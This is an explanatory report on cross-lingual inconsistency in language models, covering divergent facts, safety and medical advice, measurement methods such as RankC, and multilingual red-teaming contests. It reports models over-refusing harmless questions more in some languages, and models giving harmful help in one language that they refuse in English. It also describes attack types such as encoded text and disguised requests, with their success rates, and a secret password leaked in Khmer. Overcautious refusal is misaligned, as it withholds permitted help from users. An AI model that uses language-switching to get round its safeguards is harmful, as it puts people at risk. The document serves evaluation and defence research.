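# Cross-lingual inconsistency in language models

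## What cross-lingual inconsistency is, and when it is a fault

Cross-lingual inconsistency is the tendency of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to give different answers to the same question in different languages. Its opposite, cross-lingual consistency, is the degree to which a model's answers to the same question match in content across languages. Two answers match if they make the same claim, give the same advice or turn down the same request, even if their wording differs.

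Kreeda Bharti is an Indian sports organisation founded in 1992, and its Wikipedia article exists only in Hindi. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct founding year when asked in Hindi but often got it wrong in Hebrew. English is not always more reliable. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) found several models that could name the home country of the Saudi artist Rashed Al Shashai in Arabic but not in English, Hindi or Swahili. Across some 800 questions about 13 countries, the best of their 14 models erred 2.4% of the time when asked in the language of the country concerned, and 9.9% of the time otherwise.

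Much cross-lingual inconsistency arises because language models learn by predicting text, and far more text exists in some languages than in others. English accounted for 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) reports that Spanish makes up 4.47% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and Persian 0.88%. Researchers call languages with plenty of training text high-resource and the rest low-resource. That paper draws the line at roughly 1% of the archive.

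*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) describes language models as having "incidental multilingualism", meaning that they can use many languages because the web contains text in them, and hardly anyone set out to make the models equally good in each. Users get little warning of the difference in quality. When the paper tested five leading models on short tasks in 203 languages, the models typically attempted more than 94% of the tasks but got far fewer right.

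After this first pass over large amounts of text, developers use post-training to shape how the model answers, including teaching it to decline dangerous requests. They do most of that safety work in English. Safety research also focuses mostly on English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* and found that even high-resource languages other than English got minimal attention.

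A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws from those probabilities, so the same question can get different replies on different tries, even within one language. Piratla and his co-authors drew a hundred replies to the Kreeda Bharti question in each of several languages. The replies in other languages scattered around 1992, more widely than the Hindi ones. If the model could recall the fact only in Hindi, they should have landed almost anywhere in history. The team then pooled ten replies per language on a larger set of such questions, and on about 90% of them the pooled answers in the two languages became indistinguishable by the team's measure. So a single pair of conflicting replies is weak evidence that a model "believes" one thing in Hindi and another in Hebrew. It may just be less sure in Hebrew, though someone who asks only once can still get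 the wrong year.

### Facts, safety and advice

The founding year is a divergence in facts, the easiest sort to judge, because someone can look up the answer.

Divergence in safety means that a model refuses a request in one language and gives harmful help in another. *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early study of the problem, includes a prompt that drew a safe reply in English and an unsafe one in Chinese. Sometimes the reply in the second language is neither a refusal nor help. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a Mistral model refused in English to find a buyer for stolen goods, but answered the same request in Swahili with a garbled sentence about Google Translate. That reply was harmless, but probably not because of the model's safety training.

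A model can also be too cautious, and this too varies by language. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, in English and five other languages, to measure how much helpfulness four large open models lost through safety training. Speakers of the other languages mostly lost more than English speakers did, and in most cases they also got less protection from harmful replies. Outright refusals explain only part of the loss. Often the model did answer, but with less detail and fewer usable steps, which a reader who sees only one language cannot notice.

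Inconsistency also occurs in advice and opinion, where a reply recommends or judges something. In a 2026 study, Xu and Hu gave two models the same mental-health tasks in Chinese and in English. The Chinese prompts produced more stigmatising judgments and lower ratings of how severe a depression was. Looking up a fact can't settle such cases, and this is the area where people disagree about whether the answers should match at all.

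### Consistency is not accuracy

*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) proposed measuring consistency separately from accuracy, with a score called RankC that compares how a model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages. Separate measures are needed because a model can be consistent but wrong. In one of the paper's examples, BLOOM-3b completed a factual sentence with the same wrong answer in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. However, if a question has one right answer everywhere, a model that is right in every language must also be consistent.

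Between these extremes, accuracy is a poor guide to how often the languages agree. Suppose a model scores 60% in each of two languages. Resck and his co-authors point out that its mistakes might fall on entirely different questions. Then 40% of the questions fail in one language, another 40% fail in the other, and the two languages agree on the remaining 20%. But the model might also give the same wrong answers to the same questions in both languages, in which case they agree on 100%.

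The gap widens as languages are added. If a model is right 90% of the time in each of ten languages, and its errors in one language are independent of its errors in the others, the chance of being right in all ten is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So the model is right in all ten languages on only 35% of questions. For any two of the languages, it is right in both on 81%, so comparing languages in pairs can make a model look better than it is. The model would need about 99% accuracy in each language to be right in all ten on 90% of questions.

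The 35% is a reference point that assumes errors are independent across languages, which is doubtful because a question that is hard in Thai is probably hard in Greek as well. The share of questions the model answers correctly in every language could range from none, if the model failed on a different tenth of the questions in each language, to 90%, if all the errors fell on the same tenth.

Still, actual counts can be worse than the averages suggest. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, put 383 difficult factual questions to the open model GLM-4.5-Air in twelve languages. The model answered nine questions correctly in all twelve languages, 172 in none, and 202 in only some. On a set of 150 questions about prehistory in 42 languages, it answered no question correctly in every language. These questions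 are deliberately hard, and the figures would be much better for easy ones, such as the capital of France. *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a test of knowledge about Asian cultures, found that consistency drops sharply with each added language and that strong agreement between pairs of languages does not mean strong agreement across the whole set.

Accuracy can also mislead when a test contains only true statements. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave models true statements and corrupted versions of them, and asked whether each was true. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, accepted 88% of the true statements in Korean and 80% in English. But when the researchers replaced the subject of a statement with a random one, the model rejected only 25% of the resulting falsehoods in Korean, compared with 70% in English. It was probably inclined to say "true" to nearly anything in Korean, so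 a test of only true statements would have made it look more accurate in Korean than in English.

### Two views of medical questions

So far we have assumed that a model's answers should match across languages. In medicine, where a wrong answer can kill, researchers disagree about whether they should. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, sort the work in their field into two stances, which they call consistency and adaptation.

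On the consistency view, medical truth does not depend on language. A drug works by the same mechanism in Hindi speakers and English speakers, and doctors everywhere draw on the same international research. If the Hindi answer leaves out a danger that the English answer mentions, the Hindi speaker is worse off for no medical reason. Most test-builders assume this view when they translate an English or Spanish exam, keep the original answers as the key, and count every departure as an error. They do so mainly for a practical reason, the scarcity of medical questions written in other languages, which does not show that the key is right everywhere.

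Defenders of adaptation reply that much medical advice is not pure science. Guidelines and screening programmes differ even between countries where doctors read the same journals. To find patients at high risk of a fracture from osteoporosis, the American guideline combines a bone-density scan with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with around fifty more. Dey and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of medical test questions with scoring rules, to grade a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health, and found that suitable answers lost marks. Dietary advice for India failed because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, and advice on breastfeeding failed because it omitted American federal law.

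Both sides seem right about their own examples. An explanation of how a drug works should be the same everywhere, but dietary advice for a pregnant woman in India should not be based on American fish. Bui and colleagues could not find any set of test questions that separates these two kinds of item, or any study of which approach leaves patients better off.

A survey asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between consistency and adaptation. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. Medical professionals were split, with 65% of the Germans choosing consistency and 57% of the Americans choosing adaptation. The forced choice may exaggerate the disagreement. The most common theme in the respondents' 44 relevant comments was a compromise, in which the medical content stays the same but the way of explaining it changes.

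The survey's wording of the adaptation option is also a problem because it ties the answer to the culture of the *language*, while the best arguments for adaptation concern the place. The woman in India needs Indian advice whether she writes in Hindi or in English, as many Indians do. Bui and colleagues make a similar point about Spanish, where the person asking may be a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. A model that picks its guideline by language alone will pick the wrong one for at least two of them.

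### Language as evidence of place

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, give the everyday example of whether to leave a tip after dining at a restaurant. The usual answer would be yes in English and no in Japanese. The question is culture-dependent, meaning that its right answer varies with place or custom, and they do not count the difference as an error.

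Yet the language of the question is only a clue to where the diner is. Japanese is a strong clue, because most people who write in it are in Japan. English is a weaker one, because the diner could be in Chicago, where tipping is expected, or in Australia, where it is optional. Even a strong clue can mislead, since a Japanese tourist in Chicago who asks in Japanese and is told not to tip has been given the wrong advice.

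Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, write down how a model should ideally handle this. It should consider each background the user might have, and weigh the answer that suits it by how probable that background is given the conversation:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | conversation, background) × P

The sum is over the possible backgrounds. In a made-up example, if 95 of every 100 people who ask about tipping in Japanese are in Japan and five are in the United States, "no" gets a weight of 0.95. If the user mentions a hotel in Chicago, nearly all the weight moves to the United States and the answer becomes "yes", still in Japanese. When the weights are closer to even, it is sensible to reply that tipping is customary in the United States but not in Japan. That reply is correct in both languages, and giving it in both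 is consistent.

Real models adapt to a user's country unevenly. Miao and colleagues gave models a conversation with hints about the user, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac, and then showed them a picture, for example of a thermometer. After one hint, the best models could name the user's country about 80% of the time when asked, but their choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit improved much more slowly, so they often failed to apply what they could infer. But a model that adapts too readily, inferring a user's whole culture from a shop name, will stereotype people and get bicultural users wrong.

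Models can also give the same answer in different languages when the answers should differ. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, as an American would. Asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. The orange answer would have received a perfect consistency score. Veselovsky and colleagues call language a "noisy proxy" for culture. Japanese is a fairly good proxy for Japanese culture, but the model's orange answer did not reflect it.

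As a working rule, a divergence between languages is a fault when neither the facts nor the user's known situation explains it. Giving different founding years for Kreeda Bharti in different languages is clearly a fault. Different osteoporosis tools for a patient in Munich and one in Boston are fine, even if both write in English. If a user has said that he is British, changing the favourite author from Shakespeare to Cervantes when he switches to Spanish is a fault, because his stated identity outweighs the hint from the language.

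Safety advice should mostly be the same in every language, since selling stolen goods is a crime in both Nairobi and New York. Where the law varies, as with cannabis, a model may reasonably say different things to people in different countries. The milder depression ratings in Chinese are harder to judge. Evidence that Chinese clinicians grade the same symptoms as less severe could justify them, but without it they count as a fault. It is difficult to imagine what evidence would excuse the extra stigma.

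## Experiments that put the same question in several languages

To measure cross-lingual consistency, researchers translate a question into several languages, give a model these "parallel prompts" and compare its answers. Qi and colleagues established this method in 2023 in the study that introduced the RankC score, and researchers still use both the score and the study's questions.

### BMLAMA and RankC

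Earlier collections had more questions in some languages than in others, so comparing English with Dutch tested different facts than comparing English with Greek. Qi and colleagues kept only the questions that existed in every language and called the result BMLAMA. It has two versions, one with 6,792 questions in 17 languages and one with 3,070 in 53. Each question is a sentence with a gap, such as "Steve Jobs worked for __", and a list of about ten candidate answers. The list for this question includes Apple and Microsoft, but also Germany and the BBC. The researchers rank the candidates by the probability the model assigns to each, without having it generate an answer.

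These experiments compare the order in which a model ranks possible answers rather than their probabilities, because a sentence and its translation can get very different probabilities due to wording. In an example from *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), Google's Gemma3-12B gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is" and only 0.13 after the German equivalent, though it can presumably name the capital in both languages.

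RankC works as follows. For a question with N candidates, let P@j be the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. The score for the question is

Σ wⱼ × P@j, where wⱼ = eᴺ⁻ʲ / (eᴺ⁻¹ + eᴺ⁻² + … + e⁰)

and the sum runs from j = 1 to N. Each weight is about 2.7 times the next, so the top of the ranking dominates. The RankC of two languages is the average over all questions.

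With three candidates the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the question is the original language of *The Godfather*, and the model ranks Italian, English, Russian when asked in English but Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish. The first places match, the top two share one candidate out of two, and the top three share everything:

0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × ½ + 0.090 × 1 = 0.878

The score is high even though the model ranks the wrong answer first in both languages. If the model had swapped first and second place in only one language, the score would have been 0 + 0.245 + 0.090 = 0.335.

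With ten candidates, first place carries 63% of the weight. Two languages that always agree on the top candidate therefore score at least 63%, which Qi and colleagues treat as the threshold for high consistency. Among the models they tested, BLOOM-3b, an open multilingual model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 25% over all pairs of languages, while mT5-large and XLM-RoBERTa-large, two other multilingual models, averaged 32%. Since a question scores at least 63% whenever the top candidates match, BLOOM-3b can have ranked the same answer first in two languages for at most 40% of questions on average.

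Making the model bigger helped accuracy more than consistency. Average accuracy rose from 21% to 26% between the smallest BLOOM model and BLOOM-3b, which is five times the size, while average consistency (RankC) rose from 23% to 25%.

The team then looked for what makes a model's answers agree across two languages. Language models split text into word pieces ("chopsticks" might become "chop", "stick" and "s"), and some languages share many pieces. Across the 53 languages, the correlation between RankC and the proportion of word pieces two languages share was 0.69 to 0.74, depending on the model. The correlation between RankC and closeness in the language family tree was 0.28 to 0.40. Russian and Ukrainian are closely related and were BLOOM-3b's most consistent pair. Yet when asked where David Cameron worked, the model chose London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian. The two versions of this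 question shared few word pieces.

Qi and colleagues suspected from this that facts pass between languages in a shallow way, through shared word pieces. The correlation alone can't establish that, because languages that share word pieces usually also share an alphabet and the spelling of names. Later studies of the inner workings of models also complicate this explanation.

A small editing test gave more direct evidence. The researchers changed a few of BLOOM-3b's internal weights to teach it, in English, that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. They then asked it in other languages where Jobs had worked, with Apple and Microsoft as the only options.

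| Language of the question | RankC with English | Share for Microsoft before | Share for Microsoft after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 5% | 81% |
| Spanish | 52% | 7% | 88% |
| Vietnamese | 49% | 1% | 76% |
| Hungarian | 26% | 5% | 19% |
| Greek | 24% | 1% | 9% |

The falsehood spread to Spanish and Vietnamese but hardly to Hungarian or Greek. Shared spelling of the names does not explain the difference, since the researchers chose names made of the same word pieces in all five languages. The pattern held in all six tests, but two were rewordings of others, so the tests covered only four facts. The edit did have some effect in Greek, where the raw score for Apple fell to about a fourteenth of its former value but stayed above Microsoft's. If the result holds more widely, a developer who corrects an error in English can't assume that Greek users will get the correction.

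### How much agreement chance produces

A RankC of 25% sounds like a quarter of the way to perfect agreement, but two unrelated rankings also score above zero. The calculation that follows is this report's own. If both rankings are random, each of the top j candidates in one language has a chance of j/N of being in the top j of the other, so the expected value of P@j is j/N. The expected score is then

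Σ wⱼ × j/N

which comes to 16% with ten candidates, 31% with five and 38% with four.

BLOOM-3b's 25% is therefore only about 9 points above chance. The fivefold increase in size raised the score from roughly 7 points above chance to 9. That gain is proportionally larger than "2 points" suggests, but still small for such an increase in size.

The chance level matters most when someone compares scores from different tests. In September 2026, Qi and colleagues measured three small open models on BMLAMA, on a commonsense test called XCSQA and on MMMLU, a translated exam in academic subjects. These are the scores before any attempt to improve consistency:

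| Test | Candidates | Chance level | Gemma3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Aya-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMLAMA | about 10 | 16% | 35% | 39% | 42% |
| XCSQA | 5 | 31% | 58% | 60% | 63% |
| MMMLU | 4 | 38% | 65% | 66% | 67% |

Gemma3-4B appears to be 30 points more consistent on the exam than on BMLAMA. Rescaling the scores so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 100 gives 44 on the exam and 23 on BMLAMA, a gap of 21 points. About a third of the apparent difference therefore comes from the tests' different chance levels. Some of the rest may come from the exam's format. Its options are the letters A to D, so a model that tends to choose A in every language will give consistent answers even if it lacks the relevant knowledge.

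In the BMLAMA row, the 2023 averages cover all language pairs, while the 2026 averages cover only pairs that include English, so the difference between them doesn't reliably measure progress. The newer models are probably better, though.

### Larger models and realistic questions

All the models discussed so far are small. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) put the same trivia questions to 30 models in six languages. The larger ones were more accurate, but several with over 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that as models improve, inconsistency moves to harder tasks and rarer facts instead of disappearing.

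On some tests, though, a stronger model has closed the gap between languages. Park and colleagues replaced the end of true statements with something related but wrong. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 58% of the resulting false statements in German and 30% in Korean, although its MMMLU scores in the two languages were only 5 points apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 87% in German and 89% in Korean. Gemini also wrote the test sentences, which may have helped it, but probably no more in Korean than in German.

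Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss federal referendums held since 2021, after reading the summary in the official booklet. The models read the government's own versions in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58.3% and Mistral Large on 50.0%. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and on 82% in Romansh.

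Barmettler dropped refusals and compared the remaining answers, so a vote on which a model said yes in three languages and refused in Romansh counted as consistent. This makes models that refuse often look more consistent, yet Mistral still came last after refusing 42% of the Romansh questions. Its 82% share of yes answers in Romansh is based on only about 28 answers. Counting each refusal as a no would lower that share to about 48%, still far above its share in German.

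Chance agreement affects these scores too. Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 Plus both scored 83.3%, but Grok voted no on nearly everything. Given how rarely it said yes in each language, its four answers would have matched on about 61% of the votes even if they had been unrelated. For Qwen, which said yes about half the time, the figure is about 13%. Qwen's score is therefore much stronger evidence that it responded to the proposals in the same way in each language.

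GPT-5.4's score may have a different weakness. Its German answers matched the real outcome of 97.9% of the votes, so it could have memorized the results, which are the same in every language. It could be less consistent on questions that nobody has voted on.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which is another reason their answers can differ between languages. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News reports in six languages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi.

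The questions in each language came from different articles, so the study can compare accuracy across languages but can't show that a chatbot contradicted itself. The chatbots did worse in Hindi partly because the Hindi articles covered more local news and education, topics on which they did worse in every language. But they still did worse in Hindi when the team compared questions on the same topic.

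The chatbots understood Hindi well enough. Over 70% of errors across all languages came from the search. In 39% of errors the chatbot found nothing relevant, and in 33% it found a source on the right topic with different details. One Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but the chatbots found English pages that put it at 10–12% and answered from those. For Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Better training in Hindi would do little about this if the search engine keeps returning English pages.

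### When a model disagrees with itself in one language

Random variation between replies can pass for a difference between languages. Suppose that in both English and Greek a model gives the right answer 70% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 30%. The language makes no difference at all. Yet one English reply and one Greek reply will agree only

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of the time, and a researcher who asked each question once would report 42% inconsistency. The problem is worst where researchers most want to measure, since Bandarkar and colleagues found significantly more variation from run to run in lower-resource languages.

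RankC avoids this difficulty by reading probabilities directly from the model, but the companies behind the leading closed models often don't release them. Averages over many questions are also fairly reliable, because random errors cancel out. When Park and colleagues ran their open models five times, accuracy barely changed. For individual answers, researchers usually draw many replies in each language and compare the distributions.

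Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, did this with four models and six languages before trying to change the models' behaviour. He drew ten replies to each question at each of two temperatures (the temperature sets how random the replies are), translated the answers into English and counted them. To compare two languages with answer distributions P and Q, he used the Jensen–Shannon distance. It takes the average of the two distributions, M = (P + Q)/2, and measures how far each lies from it:

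distance = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If a model calls someone an actor in all ten English replies, but in German says "actor" seven times and "director" three times, the distance is 0.41.

Manev's averages ranged from 0.13 (Spanish and Swedish) to 0.28 (Bulgarian and Korean) across language pairs, and from 0.13 (capital cities) to 0.41 (occupations) across question types. He deliberately chose questions with several valid answers, such as the citizenship of the chess player Boris Spassky, who can count as French, so many of these differences are not errors.

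Manev concludes that the differences are not sampling noise because the pattern was the same at both temperatures. This is weak evidence, since noise would also appear at both. With only ten replies per batch, two batches drawn from the same 70–30 distribution could easily come out as 7–3 and 5–5, a distance of 0.17 with no language effect. Noise should also be larger for occupations than for capitals, because a model has more plausible answers to choose from. Manev did not check the distance between two batches in the *same* language, which would show how much difference noise alone produces.

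*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) sampled 32 replies per language from Qwen-2.5 7B for each of a set of maths problems, and found that replies agreed more within a language than across languages. Random variation between replies therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement across languages.

However, this does not mean that the model favours different answers in different languages. Let p and q be the probabilities of each answer in two languages. Two replies in the same language match with probability Σp² or Σq², and one reply from each language with probability Σpq. A little algebra gives

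½(Σp² + Σq²) − Σpq = ½ Σ(p − q)²

The right-hand side is positive whenever the distributions differ. They differ if the model ranks Apple first in English and Microsoft first in Greek, but also if it ranks Apple first in both languages and gives it a lower probability in Greek.

One way to separate these cases is to switch off the randomness, so that the model always takes its most probable next step. If the model were merely less sure in Greek, this should raise agreement across languages. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) tried this in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* with models that work through a task in steps, such as translating a passage or looking something up. They ran every task twice in each language and compared the sequences of steps. For the four models in their main analysis, switching off the randomness raised agreement within a language from 0.70 to 0.84, but agreement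 across languages only rose from 0.60 to 0.61, so the language itself was changing what the models did.

This result is limited evidence about answers, because different steps can lead to the same answer. Even unrelated sequences also matched by more than half on this measure, so 0.61 is closer to chance than it looks.

Removing the randomness from a model's replies by setting the temperature to zero can also mislead. Piratla and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash dated the founding of Kreeda Bharti to 1986 every time at zero temperature, while its replies at the normal setting averaged 1991.7, almost exactly the correct 1992. They therefore kept the randomness when they pooled replies, and pooling removed most of the differences between languages. Their evidence is the more relevant for facts, though they warn that it may not extend to languages with little training text.

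The Swiss study asked each question once at zero temperature, so some of the disagreement it found could be accidental. Chance is unlikely to explain Mistral's swing from 17% yes in German to 82% in Romansh, or Llama's from 65% in German to 94% in Italian. For the other models, Barmettler's tests found no significant difference between the votes in any two languages.

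## Safety tests and public red-teaming outside English

Over two and a half days in August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots misbehave. Security researchers call this red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. The event, the Generative Red Team Challenge, used models from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Players could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to do a sum wrong. The organisers called one challenge "multilingual inconsistencies".

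To complete the challenge, a player had to get a model to do something harmful in another language that it did not do in English, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Harm included discriminatory or culturally insensitive output and false information that might sway public opinion or someone's decisions. The challenge therefore covered both safety and factual accuracy, which most later tests measure separately.

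The cross-lingual challenge attracted only 414 of the 17,469 conversations, ranking 19th of 21, probably more because it was difficult than because the fault is rare. Players needed a second language, and CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that the challenge was rated "expert", while inventing a fake landmark was for beginners. Andreas Haupt, an MIT doctoral student who finished in the top ten, gave the models the same prompts in English and in German, his native language, and found them more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German. This is one player's impression, but German is the third most common language on the web, so a shortage of text is not an obvious explanation.

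ITPro Today gave players' success rates from the organisers' 2024 report, including 76% for faulty maths and 20% for excusing human rights violations, but none for the multilingual challenge.

Even a published figure would have shown only how often graders agreed with players, who submitted a conversation only when they thought they had succeeded. Graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%. The 76% for maths therefore means that graders usually agreed with players who claimed to have found a mistake, not that chatbots got three sums in four wrong. The models also differed a lot. According to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with extra layers of protection, all without labels.

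The judges also could not agree on whether a model had failed when a player got it to declare doctors more valuable than people in other professions. At a rehearsal a month earlier, one organiser lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions, according to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*.

The definition also counts inconsistency in only one direction. A model that refuses a request in German and fulfils it in English is just as inconsistent, but a player who found this would have scored nothing. The contest could therefore only show that other languages were worse than English. Later tests measured differences in both directions and sometimes found that English was worse.

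### The Singapore challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has since run two contests focused on languages. It ran the first in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped organise the DEF CON event. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts from nine Asian countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, including Claude 3.5 and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They worked in English and eight regional languages, including Hindi and Vietnamese. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users would, without tricks.

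Graders accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 submissions, and 86% of those used a single prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for 30.6%. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' own language skills influenced the split. The warning deserves more weight than the percentages, because if testers had written twice as many prompts in their own languages as in English, models that were equally biased in both would have produced a split of about 67 to 33. The two halves of the contest also had different aims, with testers probing local culture through names, hobbies and references in English and testing whether the safeguards held at all in the regional languages.

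The second contest, in January 2026, allows a better comparison. More than 80 testers from 14 countries attacked the same seven simulated apps in English and in one of 12 regional languages, trying to extract a secret that each app was supposed to protect. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of the request | 48% | 59% |
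| Writing or encoding text in unusual ways | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority, manners or custom | 38% | 26% |
| Wrapping the request in another task | 46% | 47% |

With the four types weighted equally, the average is 38% in English and 46% in the regional languages. Nearly all of that difference comes from unusual text, and without it both averages are 44%. Appeals to authority or custom worked better in English, a result that the DEF CON definition would have excluded.

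These figures still don't isolate the effect of language, because each tester wrote new attacks in each language. In IMDA's main example, a model kept a password secret in English but revealed it in Khmer. The two requests were not translations of each other, and IMDA concedes that the Khmer one was arguably subtler. Testers also tested each app twice, so what they learned the first time may have helped them the second. The contest used only two models, Google's Gemma 3 and a Southeast Asian model built on Gemma.

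### A joint test in ten languages

Government institutes that test AI systems have run something closer to a controlled experiment. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They made more than 6,000 new translations of existing English test prompts so that they could test models on the same prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

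The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and called them "Model A" and "Model B" in the results without revealing which was which. Human graders decided whether each reply was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

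The mean acceptability rate was 85.1% for Model A and 73.7% for Model B. Rates were generally slightly lower in languages other than English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Results were worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of them. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points within a category, so the choice of model affected a Swahili speaker's safety more than not writing in English did.

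English did worse than other languages on privacy, trailing the best of them by about 8% for Model A and 14% for Model B. Some of that is luck, because the comparison picks out the best of nine languages. With roughly 150 prompts per language and independent errors, chance alone would put the best of nine equally safe languages some 4 or 5 points ahead of English. That could account for about half of Model A's gap but not for most of Model B's. The English replies often began with a warning and then supplied the private information or a way to get it.

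English and Cantonese had similar averages, but these hid disagreement on individual prompts. Graders found replies acceptable only in English as often as they found them acceptable only in Cantonese. If each happened on 10% of prompts, for example, 20% of prompts would get an acceptable reply in only one of the two languages.

Neither model officially supported Cantonese, however, and they seldom replied in it. One answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. The test therefore shows how the models respond to Cantonese prompts, which matters to users, but it reveals little about how safe their Cantonese replies are. The Cantonese set also left out jailbreaking and crime.

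The graders compared 496 pairs of English and Farsi replies and found 21 in which only the English reply was acceptable. Most of the Farsi replies in these pairs were broadly safe but contained a bad detail. When a model was asked about a neighbour who makes unlicensed guns, its English reply advised avoiding contact and telling the authorities, while its Farsi reply advised talking to the neighbour. Other differences did not affect the scores. In response to a claim that girls should not get an education, the English reply condemned the idea and the Farsi reply only mildly disagreed, but both counted as acceptable.

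A reply can also pass a safety test because the model failed to understand the prompt. In one French jailbreak, the model was supposed to refuse to decode a message about the Moon landing. It agreed to decode it, but produced an unrelated question about the world's largest country and passed. In Telugu, a model asked about a man in Yokohama drifted into English and gave a biography of the actress Reese Witherspoon. Safety scores for weakly supported languages partly measure such confusion.

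The institutes report that they ran each prompt only once in most languages, although repeated runs in English and Japanese gave fairly consistent results. Most languages had few graders, and Farsi had one. Many translations were too literal. A prompt about misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense to the Canadian team that graded Cantonese, because the poem is out of copyright in Canada. The Farsi prompts used formal language, which people rarely use when they chat. Even so, more than 80% of the mismatches with English came from real differences in content rather than the graders' taste, so the finding of modest gaps is probably sound for these two models.

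### When a model grades the replies

Reading thousands of replies in ten languages is expensive, so many researchers have a language model grade them, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The joint test compared such a model's grades with those of the human graders. The two disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in each of English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. The amount of training text doesn't explain this pattern, since Japanese has far more of it than Swahili.

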